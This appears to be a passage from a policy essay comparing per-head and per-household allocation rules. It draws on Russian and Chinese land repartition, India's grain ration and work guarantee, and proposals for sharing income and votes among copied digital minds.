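Vasilenok asked whether a commune's way of counting affected the demand for titles. By 1911 households had titled about 18% of the plots in Simbirsk. The rate was 7 percentage points lower in communes that counted resident males than in those that used revision souls, after adjusting for other differences. Communes may have chosen their rule for reasons that also affected titling, so Vasilenok used past droughts as a source of uneven population change and got similar results. This is good evidence, but it covers one province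 and assumes that the droughts did not affect titling in some other way.

The likely reason is that recounting partly replaced a land market. Communes that counted resident males rented less land and had the smallest share of households with no communal land. During the First World War, the army drafted millions of peasants. Castañeda Dower and Markevich, in *Labor Misallocation and Mass Mobilization*, found that the area under cultivation fell dramatically, but that communal farms fared better than private ones. They argue that families moved labor to the commune because they could get land there without buying or leasing it.

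### Equal shares in Chinese villages

China began breaking up its collective farms in 1978 and had largely finished by 1984. Villages kept ownership of the land but gave each household the right to farm part of it. The division was broadly equal and left almost nobody landless. According to Xinhua's *China issues pilot work guideline for rural land contracts extension* (2026), the first contracts ran for 15 years, and those from a second round in the 1990s ran for 30.

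An equal division became unequal as households grew or shrank, so many villages adjusted holdings during the contract period. A household that gained a baby or a daughter-in-law could receive land, and one that lost a member to death or marriage might have to give some up. Some villages pooled all their fields and divided them again. Others moved small plots between the households whose size had changed.

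In 1987 the government began an experiment in Meitan, a remote county in the southwestern province of Guizhou. It stopped reallocating land when household sizes changed and planned to keep holdings fixed for twenty years. A larger household that needed more land would have to rent it.

The central government later recommended this approach to the whole country under the slogan "more people, no more land; fewer people, no less land". In its *Opinions on Stabilizing and Improving Land Contract Relations* (1995), the Ministry of Agriculture still let villages adjust holdings before renewing a contract if the holdings had become seriously unequal and many people objected. It also told villages that froze their holdings to find other work for the additional laborers. A 1998 law promised households thirty years without readjustment, but Vasilenok notes that some villages seem to have kept reallocating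 land.

### When four members become eight

Suppose two Chinese households, the Wangs and the Lis, each have four members and 12 *mu* of land (a *mu* is a fifteenth of a hectare). The Wangs then grow to eight members, while the Lis remain at four.

| | Wangs | Lis |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 mu, 3 each | 12 mu, 3 each |
| After the growth, with a recount | 16 mu, 2 each | 8 mu, 2 each |
| After the growth, with a freeze | 12 mu, 1.5 each | 12 mu, 3 each |

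The recount allocates land by need, giving each person the same amount. It also rewards household growth, because the Wangs gain 4 mu while the Lis, who did nothing, lose a third of their land. The freeze removes that reward but leaves each Wang with half as much land as each Li, including the Wang children, who had no say in their family's size.

Even with a recount, the Wangs' land per person falls from 3 mu to 2. The recount limits their loss by shifting part of it to their neighbors, and in a bigger village the neighbors bear nearly all of it. If the Wangs were one of a hundred households that each began with four members and 12 mu, they would hold about 23.8 mu after doubling in size. Each of the other 99 households would lose only about 0.12 mu. None of them would have much reason to object to the Wangs' growth, though they would lose a great deal if many families did the same.

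A family gains no land by splitting its household under either rule. If the Wangs registered as two households of four, a recount would give each household 8 mu, while under a freeze the two would have to divide the 12 mu they already have. China signs contracts with households but originally sized the plots mainly by the number of people in each household, which avoids the gain from splitting that the Homestead Act offered to unmarried couples.

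For copied minds, a recount would work like any other per-head rule, and a freeze would work like a lineage share. The timing of a recount would matter much more than it did in a village, because a founder could start ninety copies the day before the count and shut them down the day after. Counting only instances that had run for a full year would at least make the founder pay for a year of computing.

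### Effects on births

The Chinese government tried a freeze in Meitan because it believed collective ownership encouraged births. Kung (2006), in *Do Secure Land Use Rights Reduce Fertility?*, found little support for this. Two children were the norm in rural China, so Kung examined the demand for a third. That demand came mainly from a strong preference for sons, and neither the freeze nor family planning policy curbed it. The result comes from one remote county, where official limits on births may have obscured the effect of the freeze.

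In Russia the reward for having children was probably weak. Williams argues that parents had to feed a child for years before a repartition might bring the family more land, that nobody could be sure when the next one would come, and that a girl often added nothing to the family's claim. Atkinson compared provinces between 1861 and 1914 and found higher birth rates where repartition was common, but even higher death rates. Williams suspects these provinces were at an earlier stage of the usual shift from large families to small ones. Such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the land rule from the effects of poverty, poor health and distance from markets.

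The strongest evidence of an effect on births comes from Ethiopia, where rural families could also get more land as they grew larger. *Pronatal Property Rights over Land and Fertility Outcomes* uses census data from before and after a reform that ended this practice to compare districts that had carried out the reform with districts that had not. It estimates that the reform reduced the number of children a rural woman had over her lifetime by 1.2, which is a large effect. The design is better than Atkinson's, but it assumes that births in the two groups of districts would have followed the same trend without the reform.

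The Ethiopian and Meitan findings could both be right, because land rules may matter more where families are large and the state does not limit births. Land policy can also affect the sex of the children parents have. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (Almond, Li and Zhang, 2018) compared counties that broke up their collective farms at different times. After the reform, if a couple's first child was a girl, their second was 5.5% more likely to be a boy. But the reform moved families from collective to household farming, which also made them richer, so we can learn little about recounting from this result.

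None of these studies estimates how often families divided, or stayed together, to get more land. The Russian rules on passports and household division suggest only that household heads had a motive to keep relatives at home.

Even a firm finding about human births would be a poor guide to copying, which could cost far less than raising a child.

### Effects on investment and migration

Farmers have less reason to improve a field if somebody else may soon be farming it. Williams cites research finding that, after China's 1998 law, farmers who came to believe their plots were safe planted fruit trees, built greenhouses and dug irrigation ponds. Williams also describes work by Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), who found that farmers used less organic fertilizer, which improves soil for years, when they expected to lose the plot sooner. The effect on output was slight, because farmers could instead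 use chemical fertilizer, which works within a season.

Russian peasants had fewer substitutes of this kind, so Williams thinks repartition probably did more harm there. Some communes let families keep the strips they had improved or compensated them for losing them, and an 1893 law required communes to leave such land with the same family where possible. One observer in western Siberia found no case of a family losing an unusual investment without compensation. But a farmer trying something new still had to convince the assembly that it deserved special treatment.

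Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that freeing the serfs raised farm productivity, while the land reform that came with it lowered productivity, probably because the reform strengthened repartitional communes. Other research that Vasilenok cites found that the Stolypin reforms raised productivity. These results fit the view that insecure holdings discourage investment. But each reform changed several things at once, so neither result isolates the effect of recounting.

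Paying digital minds an income in money would avoid much of this problem. A recount might reduce a lineage's future payments, but the lineage would keep any computer it had already improved. If the government allotted computers instead, lineages would face the same risk as the farmers.

Recounting may also keep people at home. Giles and Mu (2014), in *Village Political Economy, Land Tenure Insecurity, and the Rural to Urban Migration Decision*, found that when residents of Chinese villages expected a reallocation in the following year, their chance of working outside the county fell by 2.8 percentage points, equal to 17.5% of the share of residents aged 16 to 50 who worked as migrants. Because the same local conditions might affect both migration and reallocation, Giles and Mu relied on differences in villages' family groups and population change, and on the timing of elections, since a leader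 who backed a reallocation risked losing the next one. This is the most precise estimate of a harm from recounting in China. It measures the effect of expecting a reallocation, so migration may fall even if the reallocation never happens.

A freeze helps people who want to leave, since they keep their land and can rent it out. Kung found that the Meitan experiment had created an active rental market. A household that has outgrown its land can also rent more, if it can afford the rent.

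### Women who marry out

In rural China a bride traditionally moves to her husband's village. Suppose the Wangs still have 12 mu for four people when a daughter marries into another village. If both villages recount household members, the Wangs lose her 3 mu and her new household gains land at its next adjustment. She may wait years for that land if the two villages adjust at different times.

Under a freeze, her new household receives nothing for her. The 3 mu stay in her parents' contract, and her father or brothers may go on farming them. China's *Rural Land Contracting Law*, as amended in 2018, forbids her old village to take back her land unless she has received land in her new one. It gives similar protection to divorced and widowed women. But a village signs its contract with a household, so even when the law stops officials from reclaiming the plot, the woman may get none of the crop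 or rent.

In March 2026, the government issued new *Opinions* on extending land contracts, instructing villages to coordinate so that these women have land in exactly one of the two places. The same applies to men who move in with their wives' families. Similar disputes could arise if a digital mind combined memories from two lineages. Each lineage might refuse to support it, or both might count it to enlarge their claims.

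### The contracts now expiring

The second round of contracts is running out, with the largest number due to expire between 2026 and 2028. The amended law sets a 30-year term for farmland and extends it by another 30 years when it ends. During the term, villages may adjust holdings only between individual households, and only in special circumstances such as serious damage from a natural disaster. Even then, two thirds of the villagers' assembly or its representatives must agree, and the township and county governments must approve.

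The law did not settle how to carry out the extension, and Cheng (2021), a law professor at Soochow University, reported that scholars and officials still disagreed about it. The government has been working out the details through pilot projects, which began with small groups of villages in 2020. In January 2026, Zhao reported in *China expands rural land contract extension pilot program* that the pilots were expanding to cover seven entire provinces and more than 25 million households.

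The *Opinions* of March 2026 extended province-wide pilots to 29 provincial-level regions and largely froze existing holdings. Villages must renew contracts household by household and may not pool their land and divide it again. They may make small adjustments only where a disaster or similar event has damaged the land and residents generally want the change. Hu and Zhao (2026) explain in *How Will the Extension Pilots Proceed?*, written for Xinhua, that most farmers want stable holdings and that frequent reallocation discourages them from improving the soil. The extension will bring the total period of stable holdings to 75 years, counting from the first contracts.

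More than 30 million households had signed the new contracts by late September, according to a Xinhua report (Gu, 2026). The shortage of land for later members remains a problem. On November 5, the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that the agriculture ministry considered the pilots to be at a critical stage and wanted local officials to look for ways to resolve the mismatch between people and land.

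Villages have little land for this. They can hold back no more than 5% of their farmland as a reserve, and they may not add to an existing one. In the village of a hundred households with 1,200 mu, the largest reserve would be 60 mu, enough for twenty people at 3 mu each. A village can also use newly reclaimed farmland, or take back a household's contracted land when all its members have died.

A household's last surviving member keeps its whole plot. If only one Li were left, that person would have 12 mu, eight times as much as each of the eight Wangs. The village would get the land back only when that person died.

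Officials are therefore encouraging villages to help households that are short of land in other ways, such as payments from collective income, help finding jobs, and public-service work. Villages can then respond to need without taking land from anyone else. But if the help increased with every new member, it would still reward households for growing, so it matters a great deal who qualifies. In a lineage of 91 that shared 10 units, every member could show hardship, and topping up each one's income would give the founder a reason to make more copies.

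## Grain rations and guaranteed work per household in India

India's grain ration uses a household rule and a per-person rule side by side, whereas Chinese villages first sized each household's land by its number of members and later stopped updating the count. Since 2013, India's poorest households have each received the same amount of grain whatever their size, while other poor households have received an amount for each member. In June 2026 the government proposed counting members in the poorest households too, but with a limit per household, which a large family could get around by registering as two households.

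### Thirty-five kilograms or five each

The National Food Security Act of 2013 aims to supply cheap grain to 75% of India's rural population and half of its urban population. The Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Inviting Comments on the Draft National Food Security (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) sets out the act's two rules for allocating the grain. Antyodaya households, the poorest of the poor, get 35 kg a month regardless of size, while priority households, which are poor but not destitute, get 5 kg a month for each member. The grain is currently free for both.

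The table gives each household's monthly ration, with the amount per person in brackets.

| Members | Antyodaya now | Antyodaya under the 2026 draft | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 kg (35) | 7 kg (7) | 5 kg (5) |
| 2 | 35 kg (17.5) | 14 kg (7) | 10 kg (5) |
| 4 | 35 kg (8.75) | 28 kg (7) | 20 kg (5) |
| 5 | 35 kg (7) | 35 kg (7) | 25 kg (5) |
| 7 | 35 kg (5) | 35 kg (5) | 35 kg (5) |
| 8 | 35 kg (about 4.4) | 35 kg (about 4.4) | 40 kg (5) |
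| 10 | 35 kg (3.5) | 35 kg (3.5) | 50 kg (5) |

A household of seven gets 35 kg of grain a month in either category. An eighth member adds 5 kg to a priority household's ration but nothing to an Antyodaya household's. Antyodaya households with more than seven members therefore get less per person than priority households, even though the government classes Antyodaya households as the poorest. An Antyodaya household of ten would get 15 kg more a month if officials reclassified it as a priority household.

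The flat rule is generous for people living alone or in pairs. The Indian Council of Medical Research recommends about 7.5 kg of cereals a month for an adult, and someone living alone gets more than four times that. They can presumably sell or trade some of the grain, so the ration also works as a small income. A flat payment suits household costs such as rent and cooking fuel, which do not double when a second person moves in. It suits grain less well, because each extra person adds to the amount the household eats.

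### The draft of June 2026

The draft would give each member of an Antyodaya household 7 kg a month, up to 35 kg per household. The department says it wants to remove inequities within the category and match rations more closely to nutritional needs. In August, junior food minister Nimuben Jayantibhai Bambhaniya told Parliament that 2,681,565 Antyodaya households have more than five members and so get less than 7 kg per person (*Govt receives 108 comments on draft Bill to change AAY foodgrain entitlement*, The Pioneer, 2026). She added that households with more than seven members get less per person than priority households do.

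These are fair criticisms of the flat rule, but the draft would not help the large households they concern. Those households already receive 35 kg, and the draft caps rations at that amount. Outlook Business' *Govt Proposes Per-Person 7kg Ration for AAY Households* reported that larger families stood to gain, which the cap rules out. The draft reduces inequality only by cutting the rations of smaller households. Someone living alone now gets 35 kg, ten times as much as each member of a household of ten. Under the draft that person would get 7 kg, twice as much as each member of the larger household, which would still get 35 kg in total.

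The economist Jean Drèze estimates that households with fewer than five members would lose between 20% and 80% of their grain, according to BehanBox's *‘Only The Name Remains Unchanged’*. About 73% of Antyodaya households are that small. Another economist, Prabhat Patnaik, pointed out that the grain saved would not go to the larger households.

The government could give every member of an Antyodaya household 7 kg of grain a month, with no cap per household, and still owe less grain than it does now. India has about 21.7 million of these households with 77.6 million members, and the government owes them roughly 760,000 tonnes a month, or 9.8 kg per person. At 7 kg per person, it would owe about 543,000 tonnes, or 29% less. It could instead give each person 9.8 kg and use no more grain than at present. Every household of four or more would then gain, and every household of three or fewer would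 lose.

Drèze observes that the government's warehouses are already overflowing, so a shortage of grain does not explain the cap either. He thinks the government wants to cut costs, though he expects the cap to have little effect on its total spending. Antyodaya rations account for 18% of the grain allocated through the ration system, so even a 30% cut in them would reduce the total grain allocated by only about 5%.

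### Small families, widows and food campaigners

The governments of Kerala and Tamil Nadu oppose the draft. Households in these southern states tend to be smaller than in the north, so their allocations would fall more. In July Tamil Nadu's chief minister asked the prime minister to keep the 35 kg ration. Anuradha Talwar of the Right to Food Campaign warned that the change could create a "North-South divide", The Wire reported. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) argued that the change would penalize southern states for their success with family planning, according to The Pioneer's *CPI(M) slams Union Government over proposed NFSA amendment* (2026).

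A founding mind that had made no copies could similarly complain that its restraint would cost it income under a per-head rule. But the complaint is weaker when food is being divided, because smaller families have fewer people to feed and no northern state would receive more grain than it does now. The better objection is that very poor people would lose food they rely on while nobody gained any.

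People living alone would lose the most. Drèze finds from survey data that nearly a million women in the Antyodaya category live alone. Of these women, 85% are widows and 74% cannot read. Each woman's ration would fall from 35 kg of grain a month to 7 kg.

Activists have asked for 14 kg per person, along with pulses and cooking oil. Without a cap, this would require 43% more grain than the present rule, but a widow living alone would still lose 21 kg. The economist Dipa Sinha argues that if the government wants to allocate grain per person, it should remove the cap. Experts interviewed by Shagun in *India’s poorest ration-card holders may see cereal quota tied to family size* also objected that families of more than five would remain at a disadvantage. Campaigners also question the nutritional reasoning. The medical council lowered its cereal recommendation to encourage a more varied diet,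 which Antyodaya families often cannot afford.

The draft has not yet become law. The department took comments until July 13 and received about 108. *Parliament Session Wrap* (Menon, 2026) does not list the bill among those introduced or still pending when Parliament's monsoon session ended on August 13. The winter session will run from December 21 to 30 (Deccan Chronicle, *Parliament Winter Session from Dec 21 to Dec 30*, 2026), but as of December 4 the government had not published a detailed agenda for it (Rastogi, *Parliament Winter Session*, 2026). Antyodaya households will keep their 35 kg unless Parliament changes the act.

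### Eight people on one card or two

Suppose two brothers live together with their wives, and each couple has two children. All eight are on one Antyodaya ration card. They could instead register as two households of four.

| Rule | One household of eight | Two households of four | Splitting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kg per household (now) | 35 kg | 70 kg | 35 kg |
| 7 kg each, at most 35 kg per household (draft) | 35 kg | 56 kg | 21 kg |
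| 7 kg each, at least 35 kg per household | 56 kg | 70 kg | 14 kg |
| 7 kg each, no limits | 56 kg | 56 kg | none |

Under the flat rule, the family doubles its ration by splitting. The draft rule counts persons but caps the ration, so three of the eight add nothing to it while they share a card with the other five. They would count again on a second card, so the cap restores part of the reward for splitting that a per-head rule removes. The third rule in the table would meet both main objections, since no small household would lose grain and every household of six or more would gain some. But it too would reward splitting, because each new household would qualify for the minimum.

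The draft would still reduce the gain from splitting. Under the flat rule, any household of two or more gains by splitting, and the gain has no limit. If all eight people had their own cards, they would collect 280 kg under the flat rule, but under the draft they could get no more than 56 kg however they split. The 88% of Antyodaya households with five members or fewer would gain nothing by splitting under the draft.

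Copied minds could exploit such a cap much more fully. Suppose a government gave every instance 7 units, up to 35 per household. The copying founder's clan of 91 would get 35 units if it registered as one household. If it registered as eighteen households of five and one of a single instance, it would get 637 units, the same as with no cap.

A different formula would not solve this, as long as the payment depends only on how many members a unit has. Copying brings no gain only if a unit of two gets no more than a unit of one, but then two members can at least double their total payment by splitting into separate units. Splitting brings no gain only if a unit of two gets at least twice as much as a unit of one, but then copying brings a gain. The only way to remove both incentives is to pay nothing. A government that wants to pay something must know more about the members than their number.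 It could, for example, establish which of them descend from the same original and refuse to count them as separate units.

Some American couples put off their weddings to keep two homestead claims, but people often have better reasons to live apart. A widow who keeps her own Antyodaya card brings 35 kg of grain a month into any kitchen she joins, and she can leave if her relatives treat her badly. If officials moved her onto her son's card, the two households together would lose 35 kg a month and she would depend on her son for food. Under the draft, her own card would provide 7 kg. A ban on splitting households would prevent some false claims, but it would also make it harder for people like her to leave relatives who mistreat them.

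### Whether a family can get a second card

The two brothers can double their ration only if officials give the second household an Antyodaya card. The second household might instead get a priority card, or no card. The act lets the central government set the extent of Antyodaya coverage in each state. If the state's list is full, the second household must wait for a place, and it then takes a place that another poor household could have had.

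| What the second household gets | Total for all eight, flat rule | Total for all eight, draft |
|---|---|---|
| Antyodaya card | 70 kg | 56 kg |
| Priority card | 55 kg | 48 kg |
| No card | 35 kg | 28 kg |

Before the split, all eight people share 35 kg. Under the flat rule, the family loses no grain if it fails to get a second card, because the first card still provides 35 kg after four people leave it. Under the draft, the first card would provide only 28 kg, so a family that failed to get a second card would have less grain than before. This risk might discourage more splitting than the smaller gain from a second card would.

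Priority cards are limited too. The ration system reaches 813.5 million people, 22.7 million fewer than the government's own estimate, according to BehanBox. Coverage still depends on the 2011 census. In 2021 the economists Reetika Khera, Jean Drèze and Meghana Mungikar estimated that relying on it left out more than 100 million people. Many states now issue their own ration cards to people the national system misses. The Wire reported Talwar's complaint that the number of households has also grown since the last count, growth that the figures miss because the next census has been long delayed.

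The ration list is therefore partly a closed roll. People can still join it, but the number of places is based on the population of fifteen years ago. This cap limits what families can gain by splitting, without anyone having to investigate who really lives together. It also keeps out people who are entitled to a ration, just as a closed roll of founders would keep out honest newcomers.

### False names and wrongful deletions

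The choice of unit also affects which false claims benefit a family. Under the flat rule, an Antyodaya family gains nothing by inventing a member or keeping a dead one on its card, but it gains another 35 kg by inventing a household. Under the draft, a family of four or fewer would gain another 7 kg by inventing a member, so officials would have to check people as well as households.

In June 2024 the Indian government told states to verify every person on every ration card. Each member must link the card to their Aadhaar (national identity) number and confirm it with a fingerprint or iris scan. A 2025 order requires everyone to repeat the process every five years. The checks are meant to stop corruption and remove ineligible people from the list.

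BehanBox cites a study by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organization, which found that such technology had helped reduce corruption. But in states such as Chhattisgarh and Jharkhand, it had also shut out a disproportionate number of people from marginalized communities. Fingerprint readers fail, villages lose internet access, and officials have cancelled cards over misspelled names.

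After Odisha made the Aadhaar link compulsory, a Right to Food Campaign survey found that 1.867 million people had dropped off the beneficiary list. The campaign also documented more than 100 starvation deaths across India between 2015 and 2019, which it blames on the same kind of exclusion. These figures come from a group that opposes the policy, and some of the people removed in Odisha may have died or been listed twice. Even so, wrongly deleting a family can leave it without food, which is worse than the government losing some grain to a missed duplicate. None of this evidence measures how often families divide on paper to get a second card.

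Sinha warns that these failures would do more harm under the draft, because a household would lose 7 kg for every member who could not complete the check. That is true for households of five or fewer. A household of eight could have three members fail and still collect 35 kg, because the cap limits the ration to five members' shares. The flat rule avoids this risk, since an Antyodaya family gets the full 35 kg even if only one member passes.

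A per-head rule for digital minds would only require a government to confirm that each instance was running, which would be easy. Under a lineage rule, it would have to trace descent, and a mistake could leave an honest newcomer sharing another lineage's 10 units with ninety unrelated minds. If payments covered running costs, wrongly removing a mind from the payment rolls could shut it down. Minds should therefore be able to appeal, and to keep receiving payments until somebody hears the appeal.

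### One hundred days of work

India also guarantees paid work to rural households. The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 offered each household up to 100 days of casual work a year at the minimum wage, mostly unskilled labor on construction sites. The adults in a household could divide the days among themselves as they liked. *Guaranteed Employment in Rural India* (García, 2025) reports that an average of 81.5 million people a year worked at least one day under the program between 2012 and 2021. The law reserved at least a third of the jobs for women, who held 54%.

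In December 2025 Parliament passed a replacement, the VB-G RAM G Bill (New India Samachar, *Winter Session of Parliament*, 2026). The new law also sets the guarantee per household but raises it to 125 days.

Both laws reward splitting in principle. The two brothers and their wives would have 100 days a year under the 2005 act if they registered as one household and 200 if they registered as two. Most families would gain little from this. In the states that ran the program most actively, García found that married women worked an average of 10.3 days a year in it and married men 4.2, so two couples together would use about 29 days. These averages include people who took no program work, and a family that lost its harvest might need every day it could get. A limit per household matters only to households that reach it, and a founder with ninety willing copies would reach almost any limit at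 once.

### Married women's work and consumption

A household guarantee also doesn't determine who in the household benefits. García studied this using the program's staggered start. It began in the most disadvantaged districts in April 2006, in a second group in April 2007 and everywhere else in April 2008. Seven states made much more work available than the others, and García compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere, before and after the program reached each district.

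The main data cover about 380,000 rural women aged 25 to 64, from seven national surveys between 1999 and 2012. García checked the results against another survey that interviewed its participants twice, in 2004–05 and 2011–12. Amounts are in 2018 dollars, adjusted for Indian prices.

| Outcome | Starting level | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rural married women working or seeking work | 40% in 2005 | down 4 percentage points |
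| Days a married woman works per year | 102 | down 14.8 |
| Days a married man works per year | 217 | down 9.5 |
| Monthly household consumption per person | $244 | up 6% to 7% |
| Wife's share of household resources | 45% | down 9% |

The count of lost days already subtracts days worked in the program itself. García argues that many rural wives had taken jobs to build up savings in case their husbands lost work. Once the government guaranteed work in bad years, families had less reason to save, and savings did fall. Husbands worked fewer days but rarely stopped working, while some wives left paid work altogether. García estimates that the program accounts for up to 30% of the fall in rural women's labor force participation across India during this period.

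Families as a whole were better off because they consumed more and worked less. But wives earned a smaller share of family income, and García argues that this weakened their say over how to spend it. If a wife's share of household consumption fell by 9%, from 45% to about 41%, she would consume about 3% less than before, even with household consumption 6% to 7% higher. Her husband would consume about 14% more.

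The evidence on work is fairly strong, because two separate surveys give almost the same estimate. But the seven states were not chosen at random. In 2004–05, 83% of rural women there belonged to disadvantaged groups, compared with 70% elsewhere. The method assumes that, without the program, women's work would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. García also finds no lasting effect on rural wages, whereas several earlier studies found that wages rose in the short term.

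The estimate of the wife's share is less certain, because surveys do not record who eats what from a common pot. García inferred it from goods that normally only the wife uses, such as saris, hair oil and sanitary pads, or only the husband, such as men's clothing, shaving equipment, tobacco and alcohol. If men came to like tobacco more, the method could mistake this for a loss of power by their wives. But other measures also suggest that wives lost power. Women's body-mass index fell. An index of whether women could visit a friend or a clinic without permission and whether they rejected wife-beating fell by about a third of a standard deviation, although many women did not answer those questions.

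### Whose account the wages go into

Economists say that a household pools its income if its spending and work depend only on the total, not on who brings the money in. If Indian households pooled their income, paying a woman's wages to her instead of her husband would make no difference. In an experiment in Madhya Pradesh that García describes, Field and colleagues (2021) had the employment program pay one group of women through their own bank accounts. The program kept paying the other women's wages to the male head of the household, as was usual across the country. Women with their own accounts became more likely to work.

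This is hard to reconcile with full pooling, since the wage was the same and only the account differed. The experiment did not directly measure how families divided food or other goods, so it does not show that the women also consumed more. García concludes that the form of payment is crucial for the program to give women more power.

Ownership seems to matter as well as wages. García cites Calvi (2020), which found that being able to inherit property strengthened Indian women's bargaining position and improved their health, and Heath and Tan (2020), which found that it led them to work more. The food act took a milder step by making women the heads of their households for rations and issuing the cards in their names. The card lets a woman collect the grain, but her family may still expect her to eat last.

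A lineage share has the same weakness as a household ration, since a founder could keep most of it. The government could instead pay each of the clan's 91 members about 0.11 units directly. The other lineages would still get 10 units each, so this would not reward copying again. But direct payment might protect copies less than it protected the women in Madhya Pradesh, because a founder able to edit or delete a copy could probably make it hand over the money.

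A copy in that position would need a way to leave. An Indian widow can live apart from her relatives because her card entitles her to a full household ration, which is also why families gain by splitting. If a departing copy took only its own 0.11 units out of the lineage's 10, it could leave without giving lineages the same reason to split.

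## Rules proposed for dividing shares among copied minds

Under a divided-weight rule, anyone who makes a copy must split an existing share or vote with that copy. Letting a copy leave its lineage with only its own fraction of the income is close to such a rule. Writers on digital minds have proposed divided weight mainly for votes. They have also suggested making founders pay for their copies in advance, or limiting how many they may make.

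### Proposals for votes and reproduction

In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum Less Wrong, participants considered how democracy could work among ems, which are human minds running as software. One participant proposed that everybody who has a vote today should keep it, and that anyone who makes a copy should divide their vote with it. The total voting weight would never change, and as long as copies begin with their originals' opinions, copying alone could not swing an election.

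The proposal covered biological as well as electronic copies, so parents would presumably have to share their votes with their children. Two parents and their four adult children would share two votes. A mind that was nobody's copy would have no vote until somebody gave it part of theirs, much like an Osage born after the roll closed.

Another participant proposed that copies wait before they could vote, as children do, so that they had time to diverge from their originals. This would stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards. But somebody could design ems that never diverge, and a founder willing to wait would still get the extra votes.

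Shulman and Bostrom give vote sharing as one example of how a constitution might adapt if humans could duplicate themselves. If humans could also have babies every few minutes, a state might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or issue a limited number of reproductive permits. They suggest similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

A bond for each copy would protect public budgets better than it would protect elections. Suppose a copy costs 0.05 units a year to run and savings earn 5% a year. A bond of 1 unit would then support a copy indefinitely, and ninety copies would require 90 units, or nine years of a founder's income. A rich founder could afford that, and if each copy had a full vote, the founder would have bought ninety votes.

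Permits to make copies could limit both votes and spending, but their effect depends largely on who gets them. If every instance could make one copy a year, a single founder's clan could grow to 1,024 members in ten years. A quota for each lineage would prevent this, but officials would have to know who descends from whom.

In their later list of theses, Bostrom and Shulman add that a state might give copies made by illegal mass-replication less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to discourage such copying and limit its effects. This proposal leaves open how much power legal copies should have, and it penalizes the illegally made copies for their maker's crime.

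A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested punishing the maker instead, by transferring the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. Another replied that this would deter nobody, because an em about to copy itself has no reason to care which of the two ends up with the property when both will be equally continuous with it. If the em made a hundred clones before anyone stopped it, a hundredth of its property, vote and guaranteed income might be too little for any of them to live on.

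### Family size and individual income

The economist Robin Hanson observes in *Em Redistribution* that societies almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few. Most debates about redistribution compare the average incomes of different families in the same country. Yet Hanson says that in the United States, financial inequality between families is only a third as large as inequality between siblings. He expects em societies to behave similarly. Each clan would deal with its own internal inequality, and any transfers between clans would depend on their members' average earnings, so the largest clans would keep their advantage in size.

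This political forecast is a reason to doubt that governments will tax large clans for being large. A lineage share requires less of a government, which only has to avoid increasing a clan's share as the clan grows. Inheritance by family branch has followed the same rule since Roman times.

Hanson also argues that transfers based on individual income would favor the largest clans. He expects competition to push most ems' wages down to little more than the cost of running them. A few very successful humans would produce huge clans of these low earners, while most other humans would produce only a few ems, each of them richer. Transfers from richer to poorer individuals would therefore take from the descendants of less successful humans and give to those of more successful ones.

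The example of the ten founders shows how this could undo a lineage share. Suppose each lineage receives 10 units, and one has grown to 91 members with about 0.11 units each. If the government then guarantees every mind at least 0.5 units, the large lineage needs 45.5. The additional 35.5 units come from the other nine founders, whose incomes fall from 10 units to about 6.1 each. The poverty relief then rewards copying, even though every member of the large lineage really is poor.

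### Four rules for the ten founders

The proposals can be compared as four rules for dividing the founders' 100 units.

- Per head: every instance receives an equal share.
- Equal per lineage: every lineage receives the same total and divides it equally among its members.
- Divided weight: every founder starts with a weight of 1. Whoever makes a copy gives it half of their current weight, and income is proportional to weight. Unlike in the forum proposal, an unrelated newcomer also starts with a weight of 1.
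- Lineage share with a minimum: every lineage receives the same total. It must pay each of its instances at least 0.05 units, but can divide the rest as it likes.

The table assumes that one founder has made ninety copies. In the last two columns, the clan has also passed off one of its copies as an unrelated founder, so the clan counts as two lineages.

| Rule | Clan's total | Smallest share in the clan | Each other founder | Clan's total as two lineages | Each other founder then |
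|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 91 | 1 | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| Equal per lineage | 10 | about 0.11 | 10 | about 18.2 | about 9.1 |
| Divided weight | 10 | about 0.08 at most | 10 | about 18.2 | about 9.1 |
| Lineage share with a minimum | 10 | at least 0.05 | 10 | about 18.2 | about 9.1 |

Under the per-head rule, the clan gains by making copies but not by lying about descent. Under the other three, it gains nothing by making copies, but it can gain about 8.2 units by registering as two lineages, and each of the other founders then loses about 0.9. If all 91 members registered as separate lineages, the clan would get 91 units, the same as under the per-head rule. Cheating could also spread. If nine of the ten lineages each registered twice, the honest one would get only about 5.3 units.

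The minimum protects copies from a founder who controls the clan's income. The ninety copies must receive at least 4.5 units between them, so the founder can keep no more than 5.5. Each further copy lowers that maximum by 0.05.

Ten units can cover this minimum for 200 instances. If the lineage starts a 201st, the government must forbid it, let the minimum fall or pay the difference. Paying the difference would reward copying again, since a lineage of 1,000 would collect 50 units, half of the whole budget. A safer rule would let a lineage start a new instance only if its own share covers the minimum for all its instances, including the new one. The lineage's income would then work like the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, and the limit of 200 like a quota of permits.

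A lineage that had grown to its limit of 200 instances could still fall short if others joined. Ten honest newcomers would bring the total to twenty lineages with 5 units each, enough for only 100 instances per lineage. The lineage of 200 could then no longer give each member the minimum, through no fault of its own. Lineages would need a reserve, or the government would have to provide for newcomers without cutting existing shares.

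None of the four rules takes into account how fast an instance runs. According to Shulman and Bostrom, digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than humans, and at low speeds doubling the speed would take roughly twice the hardware. One instance running at ten times normal speed would therefore use about as much hardware as ten ordinary ones and experience as much time as all ten combined. A participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether such an instance should have ten votes, since four years under a government would feel to it like forty. If the public paid the minimum, a founder could slow its instances down, use the hardware this saved to run more of them, and collect 0.05 units for each extra instance.

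### Why the order of copying matters

Divided weight depends on who copied whom. Suppose A makes a copy, B, and B then makes a copy, C. A has half of the original weight, and B and C have a quarter each. If A had made both copies, B would have half, and A and C a quarter each. Both copies could be made within a minute, leaving three minds with the same memories, character and goals but different incomes.

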